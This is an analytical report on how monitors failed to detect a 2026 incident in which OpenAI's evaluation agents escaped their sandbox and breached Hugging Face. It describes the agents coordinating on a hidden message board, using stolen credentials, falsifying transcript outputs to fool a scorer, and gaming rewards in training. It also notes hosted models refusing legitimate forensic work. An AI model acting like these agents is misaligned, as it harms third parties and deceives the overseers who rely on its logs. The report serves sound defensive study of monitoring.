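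A monitor can avoid many of these false alarms by flagging an upload or deletion only when it was unrequested and the task involves text from outsiders. But these two signs are not fully independent, because some outside emails ask for a file that an employee may want the agent to send.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend looking for a document that keeps appearing in the results of unrelated searches, or that repeatedly comes before safety violations. A planted document might appear in unrelated searches because the attacker wrote it to match many questions, but an ordinary document, such as the company's holiday policy, might too. Neither check would help detect an email sent to one person and retrieved once, as EchoLeak's could have been.

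Agents with long-term memory also need a record of who or what wrote each memory. Without it, if an injected instruction caused an agent to save false information, an investigator reading a later session would see only the agent relying on its own notes.

### False events in telemetry

An attacker can also influence an agent by corrupting the measurements it learns from. Zhang and colleagues imagine a coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have worked before. An attacker sends false reports that a secure encryption library has failed and a malicious one has worked. The agent begins recommending the malicious library, even though nobody has changed the model or its instructions.

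In a hypothetical case, the secure library has 10,000 genuine reports, 98% of them successes. If the attacker adds 5,000 false failures, the library's success rate falls to 65%. A malicious library with a few hundred false successes and no failures then looks much better.

The paper proposes comparing the events that clients sent with the events that the analytics system received. If clients sent 10,000 reports and 15,000 arrived, someone may have inserted the extra 5,000 on the way. Small differences are normal, because network faults lose events and programs that retry can send the same event twice. The comparison can also reveal records deleted by an attacker, whose tools may be designed to erase logs, as the mining script that Symantec captured was. This works only if the sender's count is stored where the attacker can't reach it. The comparison can't detect false reports sent by real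 clients that the attacker controls, because the two counts will match.

A second check looks for a single source, such as a customer or key, that accounts for most of a measurement. In the example, the attacker produced 5,000 of the 5,200 failures, or 96%. A large customer with a broken installation could also produce most of the failures for a library, so the team should find out why one source dominates before discarding its reports. An attacker can avoid this check by spreading the false reports over many accounts, as distillers do with their requests to avoid account limits.

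The third check is an audit of changes to the rules that turn events into scores. An attacker who can edit these rules can falsify scores without inventing any events. In one example from the paper, the rule for success is changed from the code a web server returns for a normal response to the code for a missing page, so failures count as successes. Engineers also have legitimate reasons to change scoring rules, so an audit has to establish who made a change and whether anyone approved it.

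Zhang and colleagues haven't tested how well these checks work. A team could add a more direct check by running both libraries itself on a clean machine. If the secure library still works 98% of the time, the reported failures are probably false or come from unusual installations. This test would correct the secure library's score, but it might not expose the malicious library. Even when every report is true, a success rate doesn't measure whether a library is safe, because a malicious library could do its advertised job perfectly while stealing passwords.

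## OpenAI's research environment, April to July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, while taking a test. Nobody had stolen a key, planted an instruction or told the models to do it. OpenAI's records had contained signs of trouble for 90 days before an alert led to the right response.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack vulnerable software. A model passes a task by retrieving a piece of data, called a flag, from the target. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company ran the test without the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. It relied on sandboxes to contain the models. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran and that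 could fetch packages from outside. Many agents logged in to it with the same credential.

Two outside organisations also studied the agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their joint account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), finds that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

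### The first files and messages

At 07:59 UTC on 20 April, an agent wrote a file of its own to the package server, the earliest such file OpenAI has found. On 8 May, another agent left a stray file there while trying to reach the internet. Its task was to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents it could not open.

The first message came on 12 May, during a training run. An agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its environment, guessed that other agents might have it, and left a note on the server asking them to upload it. By the next day, other agents had found notes like this one and were adding their own. The shared credential let them write to the server without breaking into anything.

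OpenAI could later date these events to the minute, so records of them existed. It doesn't mention any alert from these weeks, and probably no monitor checked for agents writing to a server meant for downloads. In its chain of thought on 12 May, the agent also mentioned communicating by leaving a note. OpenAI monitored the reasoning in many of its training runs at the time, but it hasn't said whether this was one of them.

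On 26 May, agents found a way to make the package server contact outside addresses for them. That evening, agents in another experiment wrote files to Hugging Face and set up a small relay there, using a web cache they were allowed to use and access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally published. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, but it was an early sign that agents would use other people's credentials to get what they needed.

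Around the same time, about 45 days before the first break-in at Hugging Face, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. These two behaviours later made the attack possible. OpenAI hasn't said whom the team told, but six weeks later the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the board existed.

### An alert, an outage and a restart

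On the evening of 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in the package server to become administrators and created two administrator accounts within about 20 minutes. New administrator accounts are a standard signal in control-plane logs. However, the alert OpenAI received the next day was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which services respond.

The responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

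The on-call staff had most of the facts right but misjudged how much they mattered. The agents had been assigned specific programs to attack, and OpenAI's network wasn't one of them. The staff may have thought the hacking test was enough to explain a port sweep, since port sweeps are common in hacking. The report doesn't say whether they had the authority to stop the run. If someone had stopped it and investigated further, OpenAI would have had two weeks to fix the problem before the break-in.

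Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the package server and took it down. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 the next day, almost nine days after the takeover, and found an unauthorised administrator, unfamiliar repositories and plugins that could run commands. The outage had alerted them, so agents that had sent fewer messages might have kept their access for longer.

The team revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used to become administrators and moved to a rebuilt server, which also happened to clear the message board. These measures dealt with the flaw but didn't change the agents' tendency to look for flaws. Staff had seen the board in May and again in June, but the leaders in charge didn't know about it or understand the significance of the communication. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. An agent reached the internet through the rebuilt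 server just after midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after the server came online.

### The intrusion and the alert of 19 July

The agents soon had a new message board, which they wrote in the names of directories on the package server. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. At 04:38 the next morning, a specially prepared dataset made a Hugging Face server disclose some of its secrets. By 16:07 an agent could run commands on Hugging Face's machines. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

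OpenAI describes no alert while this was happening. It had asked the agents in these evaluations to hack, with other safeguards turned off. Its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By contrast, its monitoring of internal coding agents' reasoning missed less than 0.1% of traffic, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports.

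The attack weakened partly by luck when many of the agents stopped at once at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all 11 that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why they stopped, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

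At 12:03 on 19 July, a little over eight days after the first Hugging Face secrets leaked, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual identity-related calls from roles associated with the package server. The calls came from a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have first learned of its involvement from Hugging Face, which had found the name of OpenAI's package server while investigating.

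OpenAI began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. During that time agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine underneath their sandbox and created another administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials might be able to interfere with later alerts, although OpenAI doesn't report that the agents tried to.

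On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach and that it had seen the same outside account. OpenAI announced the connection a day later.

The table gives the main failure at each step. "Collection" means no monitor was reading the relevant records, "interpretation" means staff misjudged what they saw, and "escalation" means the information didn't reach the people who needed it.

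| Date in 2026 | Event | Days until the 19 July alert | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | First stray file | 90 | Collection |
| 12 May | First message between agents | 68 | Collection |
| 26 May | Outside access, noticed by a team around this time | 54 | Escalation |
| 27 June | Port-sweep alert | 22 | Interpretation, possibly authority to stop |
| 5 July | Administrator-level compromise found | 14 | Interpretation and escalation |
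| 7 July | Evaluations resumed | 12 | Escalation |
| 11 July | First break-in at Hugging Face | 8 | Collection |
| 19 July | Unusual identity calls | 0 | Slow to stop the agents |

The time to detection therefore depends on the starting point. It was eight days counted from the intrusion, 68 from the communication between agents and 90 from the first misuse of the server. A faster alert on 11 July would have shortened only the first. For the other two, people at OpenAI already knew about the problem weeks earlier.

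### Warning signs during training

After the incident, OpenAI searched millions of past runs for similar behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed infrastructure they weren't supposed to touch. One agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the time, and received a reward.

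Unauthorised communication also became more serious during the run, with agents sharing data with each other more often. The overall rate stayed fairly constant, so a chart of it would not have shown the change. A monitor would have had to grade each message by its content to detect it.

These measures might have given OpenAI weeks of warning, but it chose them after learning what the agents had gone on to do. Many behaviours become more common during training, and OpenAI doesn't report how often probing increases in runs that cause no trouble afterwards. Without that information, we can't tell how much an increase should worry a developer.

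In the evaluations, agents were more likely to use the message board when they had more reasoning effort. This might mean that long reasoning makes a model more likely to use riskier methods, and OpenAI found that agents turned to more out-of-bounds methods over time. But agents that run for longer also have more time to find the board. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding it each hour, it has about a 10% chance after ten hours and a 51% chance after three days, even if its behaviour never changes. Comparing how often agents start using the board per hour of running would help separate the two explanations. Either way, a developer sets the reasoning budget in advance, so it can plan to monitor the longest runs most closely.

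### Tasks that no model had solved

A second warning sign was available before the evaluation began. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

To compare the two groups, let *N* be the number of tasks discussed. Then 0.93*N* of them came from the 198 unsolved tasks and 0.07*N* from the other 700:

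(0.93*N* / 198) / (0.07*N* / 700) ≈ 47

If OpenAI had closely monitored only the runs on the 198 unsolved tasks, it would have covered 93% of the tasks that reached the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one that some model had solved, though the true ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51 because the 93% is rounded.

The likely reason is that many of these tasks were impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. An agent that keeps working on an impossible task will eventually run out of legitimate things to try. Both agents in the early incidents in May were also missing something their task required.

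The creators estimate that at least 30% of the tasks (about 270) are impossible, but OpenAI's models had failed to solve only 198. The estimate may be too high. But OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was correct, so models may also have "solved" some impossible tasks by cheating. A developer could detect such cheating by deliberately including a few tasks that it knows to be impossible. Like a honeypot, these tasks would give very few false alarms, because a correct answer would almost certainly mean that the model had cheated or that the developer was wrong about the task.

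Ordinary broken tasks are harder to recognise in advance. A monitor could flag agents that repeatedly fail to open a file their task depends on, but infrastructure faults are common in large training runs, and most agents that hit one probably do nothing dangerous. This signal is better suited to choosing which runs to examine or which tasks to repair than to paging on-call staff.

### Communication between agents

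About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked for every task, according to Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation for Redwood.

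The board made each agent's log less informative. One agent could find a credential, a second could work out how to use it, and a third could copy the data. Someone who read only the third transcript would see an agent with access to another company's systems, but not how it got that access. GTG-1002 had split its work among sessions deliberately to look harmless, while these agents were only sharing what they found. A monitor that examines one session at a time has the same difficulty with both.

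The package server's records would have been easier to interpret. The agents began their directory names with "zz" so that messages would appear at the top of a list. By 13 July they had created about 1.1 million entries of this kind, most of them pieces of files. Based on a sample, METR estimates that less than 5% of the roughly 19 million other entries in the same part of the server came from ordinary use. Counting new directories would probably have revealed the problem without anyone having to understand the messages. A badly written script could also produce a high count, but whoever runs the server would want to know about that too.

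OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, so communication between agents isn't in itself a sign of misbehaviour. It was suspicious in this case because agents with separate tasks were communicating through a service meant for something else. A monitor therefore needs a record of which agents OpenAI allowed to talk to each other, as well as what they said.

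The agents also built their own telemetry. Their containers kept resetting, so one agent set up a system that posted regular "heartbeat" messages. When a heartbeat was missing, the other agents could tell that a reset had happened. Other agents left scripts that would report, after they had submitted their answers, how the test's scorer worked. The agents set off several of these scripts themselves, which caused false alarms.

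None of the agents told a human what was happening. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling one. Some agents thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. A few refused to join the attack, and many that joined acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Users complained about quality faults in Claude and GPT-4o before the companies' own alarms went off, but OpenAI couldn't count on that kind of warning here because an internal evaluation has no users.

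### What the transcripts could and couldn't show

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been extremely focused on finding solutions to the test. METR reached a slightly different conclusion, that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer. The agents could already work out any flag, but they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended flaw. In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in information about the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts.

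The agents were trying to beat a check that didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test. They could have submitted the flags and passed. A monitor may therefore learn little about what an agent is doing from its score, because these agents were attacking another company without gaining any points.

The same false belief led agents to tamper with their transcripts. They developed ways to make the log show one command while the machine ran another, or to replace a command's output with text of their choice. METR found false tool calls of this kind in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small tests, and the transcripts still showed the agents' preparations.

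OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI and METR may be describing different logs or runs. If OpenAI's monitors read the same transcripts as METR, some of the tool results they relied on were false.

These agents falsified some of their tool calls but described their plans openly in their chain of thought, even though a model can usually shape its chain of thought more easily than its tool-call log. METR looked for agents that manipulated their chain of thought to fool the scorer and found none. One agent wondered whether anyone logged its thoughts. Later models may be less open, particularly if they learn that monitors read their reasoning.

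METR's search also shows how easily a monitor can miss something it wasn't designed to find. An early sweep for deception missed the false tool calls. A later sweep specifically for tampering found the 96 cases but still missed at least one known example.

The investigation had other limits. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it misrepresented some of what it read. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, so METR's findings don't confirm OpenAI's claims about either.

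### Would today's monitors have caught it?

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the first break-in came about two days after the first 53 agents had started posting on the board, and many agents had reacted to it with obvious excitement in their reasoning. Even a monitor that caught only 5% of the agents using the board would have had a 93% chance of catching at least one of the first 53, if its misses were independent.

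However, OpenAI made the monitor better at recognising this type of behaviour after studying the incident. A monitor tends to do well on the case its developers used to improve it, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI also doesn't say which event would have triggered the page.

It gives no false positive rate either, which matters more for everyday use than for this incident. Suppose there are 30,000 runs and 1,200 of the agents use a forbidden message board. A monitor that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others gives 1,140 true alarms and 288 false ones, a precision of about 80%. In a week with the same number of runs but no message board, the monitor gives 300 false alarms and no true ones. At half an hour each, staff would need 150 hours to review them. False alarms are especially likely in a hacking test, where reasoning about how to break into something is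 usually part of the task.

The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI could publish this score for its current monitor on hacking evaluations in which nothing went wrong.

OpenAI also reports that in preliminary experiments, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Auto-review is a system in OpenAI's coding product that has another model check risky actions before they happen. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested or how it chose them.

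OpenAI's alignment blog gives some false positive figures for Auto-review, but they come from ordinary coding. In a sample of internal work from March 2026, the system approved 99.1% of the actions that needed review. Users had approved all of these actions, so Auto-review probably stopped about 0.9% of them by mistake. Including actions that didn't need review, the approval rate was 99.93%. These figures imply that only about 8% of actions reached the reviewer.

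That low coverage is deliberate. OpenAI's documentation for the system, *Auto-review*, explains that an agent can act without review as long as the sandbox allows the action. In the July incident, the agents were allowed to use the package server, and they could create a directory there with the same access they used to install software. The first messages might therefore never have reached Auto-review. OpenAI doesn't say whether its experiments sent the reviewer every action or only those that would have reached it in normal use.

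When more agents attempt dangerous actions, a monitor is more likely to catch at least one and raise an alarm, but less likely to block them all. Claw Times reports that Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions in OpenAI's own synthetic tests. If 700 agents each attempted one dangerous action and the system missed the same share, about 68 actions would get through, and any of those agents could share the result on the board.

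OpenAI also points out that its production classifiers would have flagged the models' output in ExploitGym as unsafe. This is weak evidence that the classifiers would have helped here, because they would also have flagged an agent that was properly attacking its assigned target. The flags would not have distinguished agents that followed the rules from those that attacked Hugging Face.

### The new alert rules

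OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. For Astra-class models, the requirement covers all tool use. The monitors look at the reasoning, the actions and the order in which they happen.

When a monitor finds something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't confirm that the alert is false within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

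On 19 July, a rule like this could have prevented the agents from reading the 956 secrets. Responders paged at 12:03 would have had to pause the agents by 12:33 unless they could show that the alert was false, and the agents read the secrets more than two hours later. But the 30-minute limits start only once a monitor detects something, so they don't help with activity that every monitor misses.

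To cover more of that activity, OpenAI is adding sensors on individual machines and a common standard for recording identity, network and control-plane events in its research systems. It is also setting up decoys that should alert staff when an agent touches them. Some of these measures would provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the agents write.

It is less clear whether the pause rule would have changed the decision of 27 June. The responders knew that the port sweep was real and which evaluation had caused it. They may have closed the alert as a false positive because they thought the behaviour was acceptable in a hacking test. OpenAI is therefore also writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, such as unauthorised coordination between runs, and on who can stop an evaluation. The responders had already found such coordination on 27 June, so these rules might have helped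 more than a faster alarm.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others it had seen. OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary published alongside it says "should have". *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) criticises the technical report for its lack of reflection on decision making and safety culture. This seems fair, because the report explains in detail how the agents got out but not why the May observation went no further or why staff let the June evaluation continue. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals.

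## The same intrusion seen from Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion by OpenAI's models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous agent system that got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved between internal clusters of machines over a weekend. When it published the disclosure, the company still didn't know which model was running the agents or who had started them.

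Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for only about two and a half of those days, according to *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* (Hatagale).

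### Many weak signals and a missed page

Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload. The agents uploaded datasets that made these servers return their own files and, later, run commands. The commands ran under the dataset service's identity, so a monitor for suspicious logins would have had nothing to flag at this stage.

Other monitoring did produce alerts, including from software that watches running programs and a central system that collects security logs. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate likely attacks from everyday noise in such alerts. The model helps because it can connect events from different systems. Suppose one machine in 10,000 is compromised, and an alert is five times as likely on a compromised machine as on a healthy one. After one alert, a compromise is still very unlikely, but six independent alerts raise the odds to about 3 to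 2. The model also has to recognise when alerts share a cause, such as a faulty software update, because they are then not independent.

Hugging Face says that correlating the signals exposed the compromise. However, the system rated the alert too low and didn't page the on-call staff, which delayed the response, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026). Hatagale calls this "an escalation bug, not a blind spot", and Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* gives a similar account. In *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze instead interprets the timeline as showing that the signals were never correlated during the attack, which is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's own disclosure.

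Some events were strong signals on their own. An early dataset contained a request for a server to fetch the internal address where a cloud machine keeps its temporary credentials. The server blocked the request, but the attempt was still suspicious because a genuine dataset doesn't need that address. At 19:53 on Saturday 11 July, the agents created a container with full access to the machine it ran on. Administrators sometimes create such containers for maintenance, but a dataset service shouldn't. At 21:23 the agents enrolled a compromised machine in the company's private network, and at 22:43 they used a stolen credential to gain administrator access to several clusters. An alarm on the new container could have warned staff almost three hours before the agents gained that access.

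The agents sent their commands through ordinary public websites, including Hugging Face itself, so blocking suspicious domains would have achieved little. According to OpenAI, a script the agents installed on the dataset servers fetched new instructions from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds. Each server therefore requested the same small file 720 times an hour, which a simple count of requests could have revealed.

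Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This helps only if the triage system rates the signal correctly, which it did not do in July. The company has also added critical alerts for particular kinds of behaviour and a tool that flags credentials used from unexpected places. The tool matters because the agents used a stolen signing key to make valid login tokens, which would pass any check for forgeries.

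### The log on the attackers' machine

Much of the detail in the timeline comes from a machine the agents had taken over. A customer of the cloud company Modal had left a code-testing application open to the internet, and the agents used it as a base for the whole campaign. While responding to the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this machine and matched them to records from its own servers.

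Hugging Face would have seen much less of the intrusion from its own records alone. According to noze, 4,914 of the actions, or 28%, happened on 9 and 10 July, before any Hugging Face server had disclosed a secret. The agents were then escaping from OpenAI's sandbox, setting up their command channels and looking for targets. The total of 17,600 actions includes only those that Hugging Face could recover, so the real number is probably higher.

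The agents had administrator access to the machine that held these logs, so they could have altered them. METR found that some of the same agents had falsified tool calls in their transcripts at OpenAI, so tampering was a real possibility. Hugging Face could check entries about its own systems against its own records, but it could not check entries about activity elsewhere this way.

The agents had also split up, scrambled and compressed much of the data they stole. A plain text search of the logs found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets. The investigators found the rest after they recovered the key, which the agents had left scattered across the logs. Without the key, Hugging Face might not have known which credentials the agents held. The company replaced all of them, which is a sensible precaution because it doesn't depend on a complete log.

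The commands were less informative about the attackers themselves. Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent", but METR later counted about 700 agents in the attack. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. It found that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. An agent with either goal would search for the same files.

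A search for lasting damage can also miss temporary changes. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches in its code. OpenAI says that an agent modified a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge a change, and that the branch was later deleted. Both statements can be true if the review covered only commits and branches that still existed.

### Hosted models that refused to help

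The log held 17,600 actions, too many to read quickly by hand, so Hugging Face gave it to AI agents. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched and separated real damage from distractions. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services, but the safeguards blocked its requests, which were full of real attack commands. Hatagale identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable and says they refused a large part of the work. An investigator's request, like an authorised penetration tester's, can look almost the same as an attacker's.

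Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware. GLM-5.2 worked out how the agents had scrambled the stolen data. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, including any working credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, though it says this isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

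A developer can also approve investigators in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, but only after the intrusion. Earlier approval could have removed the delay, though Hugging Face would still have had to send its attack data to an outside provider.

### How the two companies found the connection

Before the link to OpenAI emerged, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that the company had probably caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". It was reasonable to assume that humans had initiated the attack, because people had chosen the targets in every well-documented earlier campaign of this kind, such as GTG-1002's. Hugging Face's own systems had no record of the instructions the agents had received.

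The clues that pointed to OpenAI were ambiguous. The commands came from an unrelated company's application at Modal. The name of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, but a criminal who had broken into that server could have left the same trace. The references to a hacking test could also have come from a thief who wanted the test's solutions, since working attacks on real software are valuable to criminals.

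The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found on its agents' outside account. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the July breach (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The outside account and the package server's name also matched.

Each match would have been weaker evidence alone. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, and two unrelated attackers could both have copied credentials from there. OpenAI doesn't say whether the matching credentials came from that dataset. The password to the outside account had also been public. But another attacker would be very unlikely to hold the same credentials, use the same account and leave the name of OpenAI's internal server. OpenAI could also check what its agents had done in its own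 records, which Hugging Face couldn't see.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, two days before OpenAI's own alert. If Hugging Face had already found the server's name and passed it on then, OpenAI could have started investigating that day. A victim that finds another company's internal hostname in an attacker's log therefore has good reason to contact that company, which may be a second victim or, as here, the source of the intrusion.

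### Signs of an autonomous agent

A little over two weeks before the intrusion, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) published *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect an AI system operating beyond human control. They reviewed research from several fields and interviewed 14 specialists in areas such as cybersecurity, open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available information) and AI safety. They then rated 12 observable traces by how feasible each would be to monitor and how useful for detection.

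The interviewees consistently favoured two signs: over-thoroughness, where a system does far more than its task requires, and a mismatch between capability and goal, such as the skill of a state hacking group applied to something trivial. Both received high ratings for feasibility and value. Continuous activity at a pace no human could sustain received a low rating for value because it is easy to imitate.

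These ratings are expert judgements, not measured error rates. The team had no confirmed loss-of-control incident on which to test them, so the July intrusion makes a useful first comparison:

| Sign | Value for detection | What the agents did | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-thoroughness | High | Collected far more than test solutions | A thief taking anything of value |
| Capability–goal mismatch | High | Took over clusters of machines to cheat on a test | A criminal who wanted the attacks in the solutions |
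| Odd decisions | Medium | Repeated steps that had already worked | Several people who don't coordinate |
| Non-human pace | Low | 7,677 actions on 11 July, one every 11 seconds on average | An ordinary script |

The record fits all four signs, but the two with high ratings would have been hard to use during the attack. A defender has to know the agents' goal to recognise that it is trivial or that the work is excessive. OpenAI knew what it had asked the agents to do, while Hugging Face had to guess from their behaviour. These two signs should therefore be more useful to a company monitoring its own agents than to the victim of someone else's.

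HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes the agents' behaviour in more detail. Through its monitoring, the security company had found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents were storing tools and stolen data, and it retrieved 510 files from a period of about eight and a half hours. The tools could list everything in a cloud account, search old disk backups and read machines' startup logs, which was much more than the agents needed to search for test solutions. HiddenLayer found nothing in the files to distinguish this toolkit from that of an attacker with much broader aims.

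The repetition is more revealing, because a careful human would remember what had worked. The agents wrote the same chain of cluster login steps at least three times. They ran one attack against six copies of the same service within six minutes and got the same result each time. They also guessed file names one after another when a directory listing would have shown them the names.

An ordinary script might also repeat itself, but it wouldn't normally change its approach when something unexpected happened. After the dataset server refused to fetch the internal address, the agents got it to read local files instead. A skilled human could have done the same. Inventive changes of method and forgetful repetition together are therefore better evidence of an agent than either alone.

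This combination may not remain a good signal. HiddenLayer suggested that limited memory or many copies running in parallel could explain the repetition, and METR's count of about 700 agents supports the second explanation. A single agent with a reliable memory would repeat itself less, and poor communication would make a large human team repeat itself more.

The campaign's speed showed that people weren't typing each command, but not whether the commands came from an agent or a script. Agents also write scripts, including the program that fetched instructions every five seconds. An agent's activity can also follow a human schedule. GTG-1002's activity followed office hours, probably because people had to approve Claude's work.

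Elastic, a security software company, lists further signs that Hugging Face's responders noticed, including malformed commands after skilled ones and searches that mentioned the benchmark. It advises security teams to use these signs for context, not to trigger automatic blocking. It prefers to base blocking and urgent alarms on evidence of harmful outcomes, such as a data-processing program opening a command shell or someone using a stolen credential. That seems right, because an intruder with administrator access is an emergency whether or not it is an AI.

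The agents' restraint was also ambiguous. They marked every potentially destructive command to the cloud service as a dry run, which tests whether an action would be allowed without carrying it out. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but human spies also avoid damage because it draws attention.

The infrastructure-level sign that Bollinger and colleagues considered most reliable would probably have failed here. They recommend monitoring traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models, since an agent has to contact one of them each time it uses the model. But OpenAI was running the models itself, so that traffic could have stayed on its own network. HiddenLayer's discovery does support their wider argument that outsiders can find useful evidence in public. Anyone watching the two repositories at the time could have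 seen the tools being added and copied a working cloud credential.

### Decoys inside the network

With a decoy, defenders don't have to decide whether behaviour looks human. In 2024, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran an early honeypot designed to identify AI agents. It placed hidden instructions in a fake server's responses and measured how quickly visitors reacted. A visitor that followed the instructions within seconds was probably a language model, since a simple script would ignore them and a person would take longer to respond. This test is stronger than measuring speed alone because the visitor must also understand the text.

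A decoy used as a tripwire only has to detect that someone touched it, and thorough attackers are especially likely to touch it. In one step at Hugging Face, the agents obtained 136 keys by reading a single stored secret. If the company had added one fake key that raised an alarm when used, an intruder who tried three of the 137 keys at random would have had about a 2% chance of triggering the alarm, while one who tried them all would have been certain to trigger it.

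Where the decoy is kept affects what its alarm means. If Hugging Face had left the fake key in a public dataset, automated scanners would probably have tested it often, much as they flood decoy model servers with requests. An alarm from a key kept among production secrets would suggest that somebody was already inside the company's systems. But the alarm could also come from an employee testing the keys or a backup program checking them, so staff who run such programs need to know which keys to leave out.

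An alarm still has to lead to an investigation. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) connects a decoy to an AI agent that investigates whoever touched it. The decoy is a storage folder on Amazon's cloud that no legitimate program uses. When someone opens it, the system collects the related log entries and the agent writes a report.

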